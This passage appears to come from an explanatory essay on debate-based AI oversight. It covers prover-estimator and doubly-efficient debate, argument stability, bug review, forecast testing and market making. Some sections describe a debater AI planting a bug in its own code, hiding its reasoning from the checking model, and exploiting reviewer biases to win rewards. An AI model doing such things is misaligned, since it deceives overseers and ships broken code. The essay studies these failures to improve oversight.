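The condition on conditional probabilities also limited how far errors could coincide, because Bob's estimate for the tenth subclaim had to stay close to the truth even if the first nine had all turned out false. Under a condition on marginal probabilities, he may suppose that all the subclaims are wrong at once. He can always pick a set of subclaims whose joint failure reverses the conclusion and give that failure a probability of *e*, so no argument can have a ρ below 1 under the new definition.

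The factoring debate shows one problem with the 2025 rules. Bob again says that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, and the program draws the answers one by one. Under the old rules, the debaters spent the next round disputing Bob's estimate for the chosen subclaim given the answers drawn before it. In one debate out of ten, the program draws "no factor" for the first nine intervals. Bob's estimates then imply a 0 percent chance that the tenth subclaim is true.

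But the program's draw is unrelated to where the factor is, and nine times out of ten the factor isn't in the tenth interval. Alice can pick that subclaim and call 0 percent too low. If a person could look up the answer, Alice would gain 0.9 on average. She can make a smaller gain after every other draw, and if she always makes the best choice, she averages about 0.23 times the stake without knowing anything about the factor. Bob could prevent this by giving 90 percent to every subclaim regardless of the draw, but he would then be treating the subclaims as independent, which Alice could also exploit.

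Marginal probabilities remove the problem. Bob still gives a joint distribution, so he can say that exactly one interval contains a factor. But when Alice picks the tenth subclaim, the disputed probability is 90 percent regardless of what the program has drawn.

The revision changed much of the rest of the protocol as well:

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that stability limits | Conditional probabilities, up to a size of ε | Marginal probabilities, of any size |
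| Values of ρ | Below 1, and one half in the main theorem | 1 or more |
| Growth of the stakes per round | 8/ε | ρ |
| Honest Alice's guaranteed reward | (1 − ε)/*n* for a question of *n* bits | 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ |
| Growth of Bob's circuit with *q* subclaims | *q* × 2^(2*q*) | *q* × 2^(3*q*) |
| Correct answers at equilibrium | More than 1 − 4ε | More than 1 − 5ε |
| A general method for making arguments stable | Repeated voting | None |

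The corrected game is easier to play because its stakes grow more slowly. With ε at 10 percent, the stakes rose eightyfold each round in the 2025 game but rise only fourfold in the drug example. The new definition also admits proofs, which the old one excluded, although debating them takes a lot of resources because their ρ is high.

### Making a weak argument stable by voting

The preprint claimed that anyone with enough independent evidence could turn a fragile argument into a stable one. It used a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. For each step, Alice collects several separate pieces of evidence and takes the majority result instead of relying on one human judgement.

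Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps to hold, and each piece of evidence for a step has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. With one piece of evidence per step, the conclusion fails 65 percent of the time. With seven pieces per step, the majority is wrong only if at least four of them are, which happens about 0.27 percent of the time, so the conclusion fails about 2.7 percent of the time. The conclusion is then more reliable than any single piece of evidence, which is the kind of stability the 2025 theorem required.

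In a deeper argument, Alice has to repeat the vote at every level. She makes several copies of each part, gives each copy fresh evidence, and takes the majority. With seven copies at each of five levels, she would need 7⁵, or 16,807, independent pieces of evidence for every judgement in the original argument.

The pieces of evidence also have to be independent. If the seven pieces for each step come from the same laboratory and are either all right or all wrong, voting does not help, and the conclusion again fails 65 percent of the time. The debate does not check for independence, so people would have to establish it by other means, such as finding out how researchers collected the evidence. In the 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that independence becomes a requirement for safety when voting is added, because the argument with voting may reach a different conclusion from the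 original one. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge can accurately tell whether even three pieces of evidence are independent.

The July 2026 text leaves out the voting method, which would increase ρ under its definition. A chain of ten single judgements has a ρ of 10. If each step is instead a majority vote among seven pieces of evidence, Bob can suppose that four of the seven are wrong together, which makes the step fail with a probability of 7/4 times his doubt about each piece. Ten such steps have a ρ of 17.5. Voting protects against errors that occur separately, but Bob chooses which errors occur together and will choose the most damaging combination.

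## A software change that neither AI can fully check

A pull request is a set of proposed edits to a shared program, which a colleague reviews before they are added. An AI system can write one too large for any reviewer to read closely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this case to explain their protocol, and it is a good test of the guarantee's assumptions.

In the 2018 game, Alice writes the change and Bob attacks it. He might say that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input, and Bob replies that a library function in her trace doesn't behave as she says. She cites the library's documentation, and he answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number. But this works only if Bob can find the bug. In doubly-efficient debate he would find it, but Alice would have to document every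 piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer in advance any criticism he could make.

Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from its structure where bugs are likely. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to judge where bugs are likely. If he has doubts, Alice can offer tests that show the code working. Brown-Cohen and Irving also imagine a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant Python function. The function is probably full of bugs, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know where they are. Bob gives Alice's subclaims low probabilities, and she can't tell which of them are wrong.

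### How many failures a claim can survive

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that good test coverage lets Alice win even when Bob doubts that any single test is enough. Whether this is true depends on what she claims. Suppose she runs the change on a hundred recorded user requests, and it handles them all correctly. Each subclaim is that the change handles one particular request correctly, which a person can check. The table shows how stable her argument is for different claims, and what an honest Alice is sure to earn with one round of splitting.

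| Alice claims that the change handles | Failures needed to make the claim false | ρ | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 of the requests | 50 | 2 | 0.25 |
| More than 75 | 25 | 4 | 0.0625 |
| More than 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| More than 95 | 5 | 20 | 0.0025 |
| All 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.0001 |

A change to a film recommendation page may be good enough if it works nine times out of ten, but a change to a payment system has to work every time. The protocol rewards Alice least for the claims that matter most in critical software. Writing several tests for each part doesn't help, just as voting doesn't make a chain of steps more stable.

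A real debate would have to reach the hundred requests through several smaller splits, because Bob's circuit grows very quickly with the number of subclaims.

### Sound code that looks like broken code

Now suppose the change consists of a hundred parts, all of which have to be right, and the designer has set the stakes for a ρ of 4. With one round of splitting, the opening reward is at most 0.0625 and the last stake is 1. Bob says the change has a 0 percent chance of working. He spreads his doubt evenly over the parts, so he gives each a 99 percent chance of being right.

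If the change is sound, Alice gets no opening reward, and she gains nothing in round 1 because Bob is consistent. She then picks a part and says 99 percent is too low. The person confirms the part is right, and she earns 0.01.

If one part is broken and nobody knows which, Alice earns zero on average, as in the factoring debate, but she still earns 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100. So nearly every debate about the broken change goes exactly like the debate about the sound one. Bob also has a reason to reject the sound change, because Alice would have received 0.0625 if he had truthfully said 100 percent.

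Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this result. Their protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones, so they prefer to reject both. Alice can still win if she finds one stable argument for the same conclusion, however many fragile ones there are.

Thomas Kwa asked in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post for a claim that might have no stable argument. One candidate is that the tallest person alive is a man. Suppose there are four billion men and four billion women, their heights follow bell curves of equal width, and the debaters know only how often a random man is taller than a random woman. If that figure is 50 percent, the tallest person is equally likely to be a man or a woman. At 55 percent, the tallest person is about 76 percent likely to be a man, and at 60 percent, about 91 percent likely. A five-point error in the debaters' figure can therefore change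 this probability by 26 points.

Alice could instead name a very tall man and compare him with every woman alive, but that would take four billion comparisons, and one mistake could overturn her conclusion. She would do better to cite several independent records of unusually tall people.

### Whether it is enough to be safe

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the original problem as telling honest arguments from dishonest ones when both are long and fragile. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said the new protocol shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious this problem is, since rejecting both kinds of argument was always an option. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable amount of time, write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. They also believe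 many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to verify. If they are right, a protocol that rejects fragile arguments gives up much of what people would want from a highly capable system.

Jacob Pfau of AISI questioned this assessment. He could see why the result might not impress people who already knew that obfuscated arguments threatened only the usefulness of debate. But he expected most people who know about the problem to learn something important from a proof that debaters don't benefit from giving false answers. The protocol also does better than a judge who rejects every long argument, since it rewards long arguments backed by enough independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that much empirical science and many legal cases may rely on arguments of this kind.

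They suggest requiring the debaters to prove all mathematical subclaims in Lean, a proof checker, and to debate only the rest. Alice could prove, for example, that a sorting function in her pull request correctly sorts every possible list. The debate would treat the proof as one subclaim with almost no room for doubt, however many steps it has. People would still have to judge whether the program needs a sorted list at that point.

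Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it optimistic to hope that every relevant problem is either precise mathematics or a matter of evidence that tolerates some errors. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates give reason to doubt this. The honest arguments in those debates had many steps, and an error in any one of them could undermine the whole argument. The steps were ordinary statements about things like the forces on an iceberg, and nobody can give such statements directly to a proof checker.

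Barnes is right about what the protocol fails to do, but she doesn't claim to know how often this failure matters. She thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. It may also be harder than she once thought to build an obfuscated argument for any given claim. But she mentions as a counterexample unsupervised translation, in which a system learns to translate without seeing translated texts. Such a system may translate a sentence correctly and still have no short, stable argument for its translation.

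She would also like a protocol that can detect whether the debaters would find a flaw if there were one. Someone who knows number theory can quickly tell whether a lemma in the proof of a primality test is correct, but this knowledge doesn't help them find the interval that contains a factor.

Bob could test Alice's knowledge by planting a bug in a copy of her change and asking a fresh copy of Alice which part contains it. This would adapt an idea from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which is to challenge her with related problems that Bob has already solved. If she finds the planted bug every time, her failure to find one in the original is evidence that the original has no bugs. But the bugs Bob can plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

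### Experiments that could settle it

There is little evidence on how often true claims have stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues left the box for this evidence blank in their safety case sketch.

Pfau proposes a set of questions he calls "proof advice", such as whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. Only the debaters can see the proof. The dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't settle the dispute. The honest debater has to argue from taste and experience, for instance that one approach is more natural than another. Researchers often need this kind of advice, such as which experiment to run next, but here they can look up the right answer in the textbook. Pfau admits it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

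Barnes and Irving both want more experiments with people. Irving considers the studies since 2020 too weak to detect obfuscated arguments at all. Barnes recommends well-informed, well-trained judges who spend a long time on each debate, and she would test whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Researchers who only want to show a significant improvement over a baseline need many debates, so they have to keep each one inexpensive and shallow. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, for example, people were clearly more accurate after reading a debate than without one, but nowhere near as reliable as Barnes has in mind.

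### What Alice has to know about her own code

A stable argument guarantees Alice a reward only if she also knows the answers to her own subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *A*-provability, where *A* stands for the set of programs that Alice could be. There has to be one program in this set that does the following for almost every question:

- It gives the right answer to the question.
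- It gives the right answer to every subclaim that appears anywhere in the decomposition, including those the debate never reaches.
- It supplies every piece of evidence that a person would need at the end.

A model may write working code that doesn't meet this standard. It could have learned from millions of examples that a certain way of handling dates avoids errors, and still be unable to say what each line does when a leap year begins. Buhl and colleagues expect a similar problem in research. Some truths may be reachable only through rules of thumb that a system has learned from many cases, and turning these into step-by-step arguments could take enormous trees of subclaims, if it is possible at all.

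Irving lists stability, compactness and *A*-provability as the three requirements for an honest argument. These requirements are in tension. A hundred tests can make a claim more stable than ten, but Alice then has to know the correct result of every one. Barnes also sees a trade-off between stability and compactness. She cares most about how quickly the debate, as it moves through the tree, produces evidence about which debater is dishonest.

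If Alice doesn't know which of her subclaims are true, a true answer may earn her too little. The soundness theorem still holds, because its limit on what she can gain from false answers doesn't depend on her knowing this.

### What Bob has to know about Alice

Alice may know more than Bob about a pull request because she wrote it. Suppose it has ten modules, all of which must work, and she has planted a bug in one of them. She says that the change works. Bob sees the program crash, so he gives the change a 0 percent chance of working. But he can't find the bug, and he gives each module a 90 percent chance. Alice picks the module with her bug and says that 90 percent is too high. When the person confirms that the module is broken, she earns 0.9. With the same stakes as before, she would have earned only 0.0625 if she had been honest and the change had worked.

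In the theorem, Bob's circuit can consult Alice and lower that estimate in advance. Language models would need Irving's substitute, which uses two similar models and lets Bob see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice were a programming agent, Bob would see the files she opened, the tests she ran and her failed attempts. A commenter called Gurkenglas complained that he couldn't find this assumption stated anywhere. Irving replied that he and his colleagues had taken it for granted for years, and summed it up as a rule that B must know what A knows.

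This rules out having a small, cheap model review the code of a large, expensive one, which developers might find attractive. It also makes hidden reasoning a problem, because if Alice can plan a bug without leaving any trace in what Bob sees, they no longer have the same knowledge, even if they are copies of the same model.

### What the human reviewer may get wrong

As in the letter game, Alice can exploit any mistake that people make regularly. If reviewers tend to approve neatly commented code, she can steer the debate towards a broken function with excellent comments. Irving is especially worried about plans to use methods like debate to supervise automated research on AI safety, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

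In the safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. People may systematically misjudge the code, and the model that imitates them in most debates may wrongly predict what they would say. Researchers could measure human errors in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but the results may not carry over to other fields, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. One suggestion is to let debaters block questions on which they think people are likely to be biased.

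The choice of judges also matters. Barnes and Christiano found that workers from an online service often judged debates carelessly or reasoned poorly. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

Even a careful reviewer can miss a word that changes meaning between subclaims. Alice might say that a function is safe for all "valid" files, meaning files that aren't empty, and that the program only passes it "valid" files, meaning files with the right extension. Both statements can be true, and the function can still crash on an empty file. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate doesn't penalize this kind of shift, whereas cross-examination does.

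### What a developer would see

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. They wrote the sketch shortly before Brown-Cohen and Irving published prover-estimator debate, and they say the protocol will return no answer for unstable questions.

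The published rules instead require Alice to answer yes or no, and they set no payoff for silence. In the example with a hundred parts, she earned 0.01 for truthfully saying that the sound change works. If she had said that it doesn't, the draw would have matched her answer and earned her 0.0725. Against this Bob, she does better by giving a false answer about a sound change. Bob can respond by raising his first estimate, and the theorem doesn't determine which answer she will end up giving. It includes questions without a stable argument among those she may get wrong. Rejecting good code is usually less dangerous than accepting bad code, but if the question is "Does this change contain a security hole?", a false "no" is the dangerous answer.

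A developer could add the missing option by repeating the debate on one question and withholding Alice's answer if her average score is too low. Completeness supports this because a well-trained Alice who has a true answer and a stable argument she understands earns at least the guaranteed reward on that question, whatever Bob does. But a high average doesn't prove her answer is true, because soundness limits her gains only over many questions.

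The result of a single debate is even less informative. Suppose the claim is that Alice's change handles more than 75 of the hundred requests, the stakes are set correctly for a ρ of 4, and the change handles all of them. Bob gives the claim a probability of 90 percent because such claims have been true that often, and his estimates for the requests are consistent with this. Alice says each time that his estimate is too low. She scores 0.1125 in 81 percent of debates, but her score is negative in 10 percent, even though she has made no mistake. The difference comes from two random draws based on Bob's estimates, and these draws contain no new information about the code.

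The only new information is the person's judgement of one request. If the change fails on 25 of the requests, the claim is false. But when nobody knows which requests fail, three out of four debates look the same as they would for a sound change. A developer who was 90 percent confident in the claim should be about 92 percent confident after seeing the person confirm the request.

Buhl and colleagues rely on more than a single debate. They want to show that the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of its actions, and that it would take many bad actions to cause serious harm. The agent's actions are also debated, and its training continues while it works. They would debate the final paper several times and use it only if it passes every debate. If each debate had an independent one in four chance of exposing a false claim, sixteen debates would miss it about 1 percent of the time.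 If only one part in a hundred is broken, and each debate checks a random part, the same confidence takes about 460 debates.

Repeating debates doesn't help if the reviewers make the same mistake every time. Buhl and colleagues also say that their argument doesn't work where a few errors can do great harm, and one wrong line in a payment system may do that. Even for the offline data centre, they don't consider the argument strong with current techniques.

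## When one AI says 60 percent and the other says 70

A reviewer can run one of the hundred requests to see whether the software handles it, but a judge can't check a forecast that way. Suppose a concert organiser asks whether it will rain in London next Saturday. Alice says there is a 70 percent chance and Bob says 60 percent. The organiser will hire a tent only if the chance is above 65 percent, so she needs to know whose number to use.

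Suppose Alice says the chance of rain on Saturday is 70 percent and Bob says 60. The judge can't find out who is right by waiting to see whether it rains. The simplest rule gives the win to the AI whose number is closer to what happened, so Alice wins if it rains and Bob wins if it stays dry. If the chance of rain really is 60 percent, Alice wins six times in ten with the wrong number. She would win just as often by saying 99 percent, so the rule creates the incentive to exaggerate that Barnes and Christiano warned about.

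### Scoring by squared error

Forecasters avoid this problem with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the best average score for stating exactly what she believes. The best-known one is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a rain forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it is dry | Average if the chance is 60% | Average if the chance is 70% |
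|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Alice, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second part is zero only if the forecast is exactly right. An error of 10 percentage points adds 0.1², or 0.01, so a forecast with that error scores 0.01 worse on average than one that is exactly right.

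This lead is too small to see on any one Saturday. Alice is ahead by 0.07 if it rains and behind by 0.13 if it is dry. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.098 if Bob is right and 0.092 if Alice is. Both are more than nine times the average lead.

To discourage exaggeration, the reward in training has to be the difference in scores, not just a win for the debater with the lower score. If Alice says 99 percent when the true chance is 60 percent, she then loses an average of 0.15 per question compared with saying 60 percent.

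### How many answers it takes

If Alice puts the chance of rain at 70 percent and Bob puts it at 60 on many Saturdays, Alice has the better total Brier score if it rains on more than 65 percent of them. Even if the true chance is 60 percent, as Bob says, Alice will be ahead 38 percent of the time after ten Saturdays and 13 percent of the time after a hundred.

To get the chance of a wrong verdict down to 5 percent, the share of rainy days has to stay within 5 points of the truth 95 percent of the time on the side that matters. By the normal approximation, this takes

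(1.645 × 0.49 / 0.05)² ≈ 260

independent answers, where 0.49 is the standard deviation of a single answer when the chance is 60 percent. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of error to *e*^(−2*n* × 0.05²) for *n* answers, which requires about 600. It asks for more because it holds without any approximation and takes no account of how much the answers vary.

The number of answers depends heavily on how far apart the two estimates are:

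| Bob's estimate | Alice's estimate | Answers needed (normal approximation) | Answers needed (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 26,000 | 60,000 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,040 | 2,400 |
| 60% | 70% | 260 | 600 |
| 60% | 80% | 65 | 150 |
| 60% | 90% | 29 | 67 |

If the disputed number is the share of people who would see a flaw in a study, the judge can check it by asking 600 people this week. The judge can't check a probability for next Saturday this way, because that Saturday happens only once. The organiser could compare the two AIs' estimates over other Saturdays, but 260 of them take five years, and the AIs would have to disagree by the same amount each time.

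She could collect forecasts faster by asking about many towns on the same day, but one weather front may bring rain to all of them. If the answers come in groups of ten that always match, 260 answers provide only as much evidence as 26 independent ones, and the chance of picking the wrong AI is still about 30 percent.

### What doubly-efficient debate does with the dispute

Doubly-efficient debate can settle a disagreement about a single human judgement, such as whether 60 or 70 percent of people would see a flaw in a study. But the judge tests only Alice's number. If she says 70 percent and the true share is 69 percent, she loses when *K* is 1, even though Bob's estimate of 60 percent is much worse.

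Polling people on whether it will rain on Saturday doesn't give the probability of rain, because the human judgement oracle returns only "yes" or "no". If everyone thinks rain is 60 percent likely, they may all answer "yes", and the poll will show 100 percent.

The organiser could instead write a forecasting plan that calls for human judgement, for instance about which weather models to trust. Different people would reach different conclusions, so the plan produces the answer "rain" with some probability. If Alice puts this probability at 70 percent and Bob puts it at 60, the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers the dispute only if Alice is right, because 60 percent lies in the gap between one third and two thirds.

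The proof uses the figures of two thirds and one third only in its last step, so the same calculation also covers probabilities between them. If the plan ends in "rain" 60 percent of the time, Alice wins at least 57 percent of debates when she follows the rules, whatever Bob does, and at most 64 percent when Bob follows them, whatever she does. A judge who repeats the debate many times and takes the majority result will therefore almost certainly side with Alice. But the protocol has Alice claim that the probability is at least two thirds, which is false. The majority result shows only that the plan is more likely to end in "rain" than "dry", which neither AI disputed.

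A designer could bring the dispute within the guarantee with a new plan that carries out the old one forty times, with different people making the judgements, and ends in "yes" if at least 27 runs end in "rain". This happens about 21 percent of the time if Bob is right and 70 percent if Alice is right, so the theorem now covers both cases. However, the new plan is more sensitive to small errors. Its *K* can be 5.4 times as large, and since the number of human answers grows with *K*², the judge may need almost thirty times as many.

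Even then, if people trust poor weather models, the plan can end in "rain" 70 percent of the time when the actual chance of rain on Saturday is 40 percent.

### What prover-estimator debate does with it

In prover-estimator debate, only Bob states a probability. The dispute therefore takes a different form: Bob says 60 percent, and Alice says this is too low. Suppose for the moment that somebody can reveal at once whether it will rain, and that the stake is 1. Alice gains 0.4 if it rains and loses 0.6 if it doesn't. If it rains on 70 percent of the days when she makes this call, she gains an average of

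0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10.

If it rains on 60 percent of them, she gains nothing on average. She gains by knowing whether Bob's number is too high or too low, and she doesn't have to state a better one.

Two different probabilities of rain for the same Saturday can both be safe for Bob to give, depending on what he knows. Suppose it rains on 600 of 1,000 Saturdays. Half of the Saturdays have a certain pattern of air pressure over the Atlantic, and it rains on 70 percent of those and 50 percent of the others. If Bob doesn't know about the pattern, he says 60 percent every time. If he does, he says 70 percent when he sees it and 50 percent when he doesn't.

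If Alice doesn't know about the pattern, she can't profit from either Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of indistinguishable estimates lets her use Bob's stated number, but that doesn't help her here, because it rains on 60 percent of the days when the first Bob says 60 and on 70 percent of the days when the second Bob says 70.

If Alice knows about the pattern, she gains 0.10 on average against the first Bob, and training would push Bob to take the pattern into account. The corrections in the factoring proof taught him about numbers with close factors in the same way. Bob's probability estimates therefore become as informative as Alice's knowledge requires, but nothing makes them more informative than that.

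The protocol's guarantee concerns Alice's answer to the original question, which has to be "yes" or "no". "Yes" is the better answer whether the chance of rain is 60 or 70 percent, so her answer can't help the organiser choose between the two numbers. The theorem that a trained Alice answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly also assumes that she can know almost all the answers, and nobody knows next Saturday's weather. If rain is 60 percent likely, even the best possible Alice will be wrong four times in ten.

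A person who settles the last round before Saturday can confirm that the latest chart shows a front approaching, but not that it will rain. Alice then earns a reward for a sound argument that rain is likely, whether or not it rains.

### Whether to hire the tent

The organiser's threshold of 65 percent could come from her costs. Suppose hiring the tent costs £6,500, and rain would cost her £10,000 without it. If the chance of rain is 60 percent, going without the tent costs £6,000 on average, so she saves £500 by not hiring it. If the chance is 70 percent, going without it costs £7,000 on average, so she saves £500 by hiring it.

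Believing the wrong AI therefore costs her £500 on average. That is small compared with the £10,000 at risk, and for one concert she could reasonably toss a coin to decide which AI to believe. But it would take 260 concerts to find out which AI is right, and over that many the average loss adds up to £130,000.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't protect her from this loss. She never hires a tent with the first Bob from the example above, but with the second she hires one on the 500 Saturdays when the pattern is present and saves £500 on average each time, or £250,000 over the thousand Saturdays. If Alice doesn't know about the pattern, both Bobs do equally well in the debate, so the organiser can't tell from their rewards that the first Bob is costing her money.

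The organiser might ask a question that already contains her threshold, such as "Do more than 65 of these 100 weather model runs show rain?" This has a definite answer that Alice can know and people can check. But if 70 runs show rain, five wrong ones are enough to make the claim false, so ρ is 14 and an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only about 0.005 with one round of splitting. The answer would also be only about the model runs, so somebody would still have to establish that the model forecasts London's weather well.

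### When an estimate feeds into a longer argument

The difference between 60 and 70 percent can grow or shrink when the estimate is one step in a larger argument. Suppose an argument has five independent steps, and Bob puts each at 60 percent while Alice puts each at 70 percent.

| The conclusion holds if | Bob, 60% per step | Alice, 70% per step |
|---|---|---|
| One particular step holds | 60% | 70% |
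| All five steps hold | 8% | 17% |
| At least three of the five hold | 68% | 84% |
| At least one of the five holds | 99.0% | 99.8% |

When all five steps have to hold, the gap is 9 points, slightly smaller than before, but Alice's figure is more than twice Bob's. An insurer who had to pay £10,000 if all five held would need to charge £1,681 by Alice's estimate and £778 by Bob's. The gap widens to 16 points if most of the steps have to hold, and the disagreement hardly matters if only one does.

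Whether the disagreement changes a decision depends on the threshold and on which steps have to hold. With a threshold of 65 percent, the AIs reach different decisions only when everything depends on one particular step. If all five steps have to hold, both AIs are far below the threshold, and if a majority of three is enough, both are above it. With a threshold of 75 percent, they would reach different decisions only under the majority rule.

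These figures also hold only if the five steps are independent. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, all four rows of the table would show 60 and 70 percent.

### A forecaster who knows nothing can pass

A Brier score ranks two weather forecasters, but it doesn't show whether either knows anything about the weather. Economists and statisticians have asked whether a tester who knows nothing about the weather herself could find out from a long record of forecasts and outcomes.

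Calibration is an obvious test, but a weak one even when nobody tries to cheat. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 60 percent of the days when he says 60 percent, and likewise for every other number he uses. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry one is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50 percent every day. The Brier score separates them, giving 0 to the first and 0.25 to the second.

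A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass the calibration test in places where the weather follows no simple pattern. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can keep every day dry when the forecast chance of rain is 50 percent or more and make it rain when the chance is lower, so the forecaster is never calibrated. But if the forecaster chooses between nearby numbers at random, the opponent can't know which one will be announced. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a suitable random strategy passes the test whatever the weather does.

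Feinberg and Stewart (2008) explain in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* that the general reason is a minimax argument. If the forecaster knew how his opponent chose the weather, he could announce the true probabilities and pass any fair test. Under suitable conditions, it follows that some single random strategy passes against every opponent.

More elaborate tests don't solve the problem. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, describe Sandroni's result that if a test never fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. Olszewski, Sandroni and Shmaya later extended this to every test based on one forecaster's day-by-day predictions.

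There are ways around these results, but each requires something extra:

- The tester can demand a complete theory on the first day, with a forecast for every future day and every possible history up to that day. Feinberg and Stewart cite a proof that a good test of this kind exists which an ignorant forecaster can't cheat.
- She can start with her own beliefs about how the weather might work and accept a small risk of failing a real expert. Stewart shows that effective testing of a single forecaster is then generally possible.
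- She can assume that an ignorant forecaster has limited computing power, or that the weather follows one of a restricted set of processes.

The first of these is more realistic for AI systems than for people. A tester can give copies of a language model thousands of invented weather records and ask each copy what it would forecast next, although she can't cover every possible history.

Prover-estimator debate uses the same fact as a defence, because Bob could pass all of Alice's tests in the factoring example without knowing where the factor was.

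### Two forecasters can expose each other

In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show that when there are two forecasters, a simple test can identify which one knows the true probabilities. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the subject and can reach any level of precision she wants in a fixed amount of time.

She starts by treating both experts as equally likely to be the informed one. After each day, she multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened. If Saturday is wet, she multiplies Alice's weight by 0.7 and Bob's by 0.6, which gives Alice a 54 percent chance of being the informed one. If it is dry, she multiplies by 0.3 and 0.4 instead, and Bob's chance rises to 57 percent. A single day provides almost no evidence, but if it rains on 156 of 260 Saturdays, exactly 60 percent, the odds in Bob's favour are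 about 350 to 1.

The test identifies the informed expert unless the other expert's forecasts were close to his on all but a limited number of days. If Bob says 60 percent and Alice says 61, for example, the same 260 Saturdays give odds of only about 1.06 to 1. It then matters little which of them the organiser follows, unless her threshold lies between the two numbers.

Feinberg and Stewart use a different comparison, called cross-calibration. The tester looks only at the days when one forecaster gives a particular number and the other gives a different one. On the days when Alice says 70 and Bob says 60, it can't rain both 70 and 60 percent of the time, so if this disagreement continues forever, at least one of them must fail. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes. One who doesn't will fail under all but a small set of possible weather processes, although "small" here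 is a topological term and doesn't mean improbable.

Whether both forecasters pass also depends on how the tester groups the forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart divide the scale from 0 to 100 into equal intervals. With ten intervals, Bob's 60 percent falls in the interval from 50 to 60, and Alice's 70 percent in the interval from 60 to 70. If it rains on exactly 60 percent of days, both pass, because 60 is on the boundary between their intervals. With twenty intervals, Bob's interval runs from 55 to 60 and Alice's from 65 to 70, so they can't both pass.

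Kavaler and Smorodinsky let the tester return a third verdict, "inconclusive". They construct a test that never names the wrong expert when one of the two is right, but it may need an infinite record to reach a verdict, and even that isn't always enough. If Alice and Bob differ by 10 points on the first day, 5 on the second, 2.5 on the third and so on, their forecasts converge so quickly that no test can be certain of identifying which of them is informed.

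All these guarantees are most informative when one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities. If the real chance of rain is 65 percent, Alice and Bob have the same average Brier score, and neither is right. If it is 30 percent, Bob scores better and the organiser should follow him, but his 60 percent is still twice the true figure.

Two ignorant forecasters are a more serious problem. Feinberg and Stewart point out that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test offers no protection when both forecasters choose their forecasts strategically, because it only shows which did better. A stricter form of cross-calibration prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, except on a small set of possible weather records, but it also fails some forecasters who know the truth. The stricter test works only if the forecasters make their random choices independently, since two who coordinate could act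 as a single forecaster.

That condition is awkward for debate, because Irving wants the two debaters to be the same model or similar ones. Similar models are also likely to make similar mistakes, and comparing them can't reveal a mistake they share. If both have learned from the same faulty rainfall records, they may both estimate 60 percent every Saturday, and the organiser couldn't learn from comparing their results that the true figure is 70.

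## Market making: one AI predicts a belief and another tries to move it

Finding out which of two rain forecasters is more accurate means waiting to compare many forecasts with the weather. A training method can avoid the wait by rewarding AI systems according to what a person ends up believing. Hubinger (2020) proposed such a method in *AI safety via market making*. One AI, the predictor, states the probability that a human judge will give to an answer at the end. A second AI, the adversary, writes arguments for the judge and earns a reward when an argument moves the prediction. This continues until the prediction stops changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and states a probability, which is used to score the predictor.

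After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. When asked a question, the predictor should give the probability the judge would settle on after hearing every relevant argument, without anyone having to write those arguments out.

### Two arguments about a bridge

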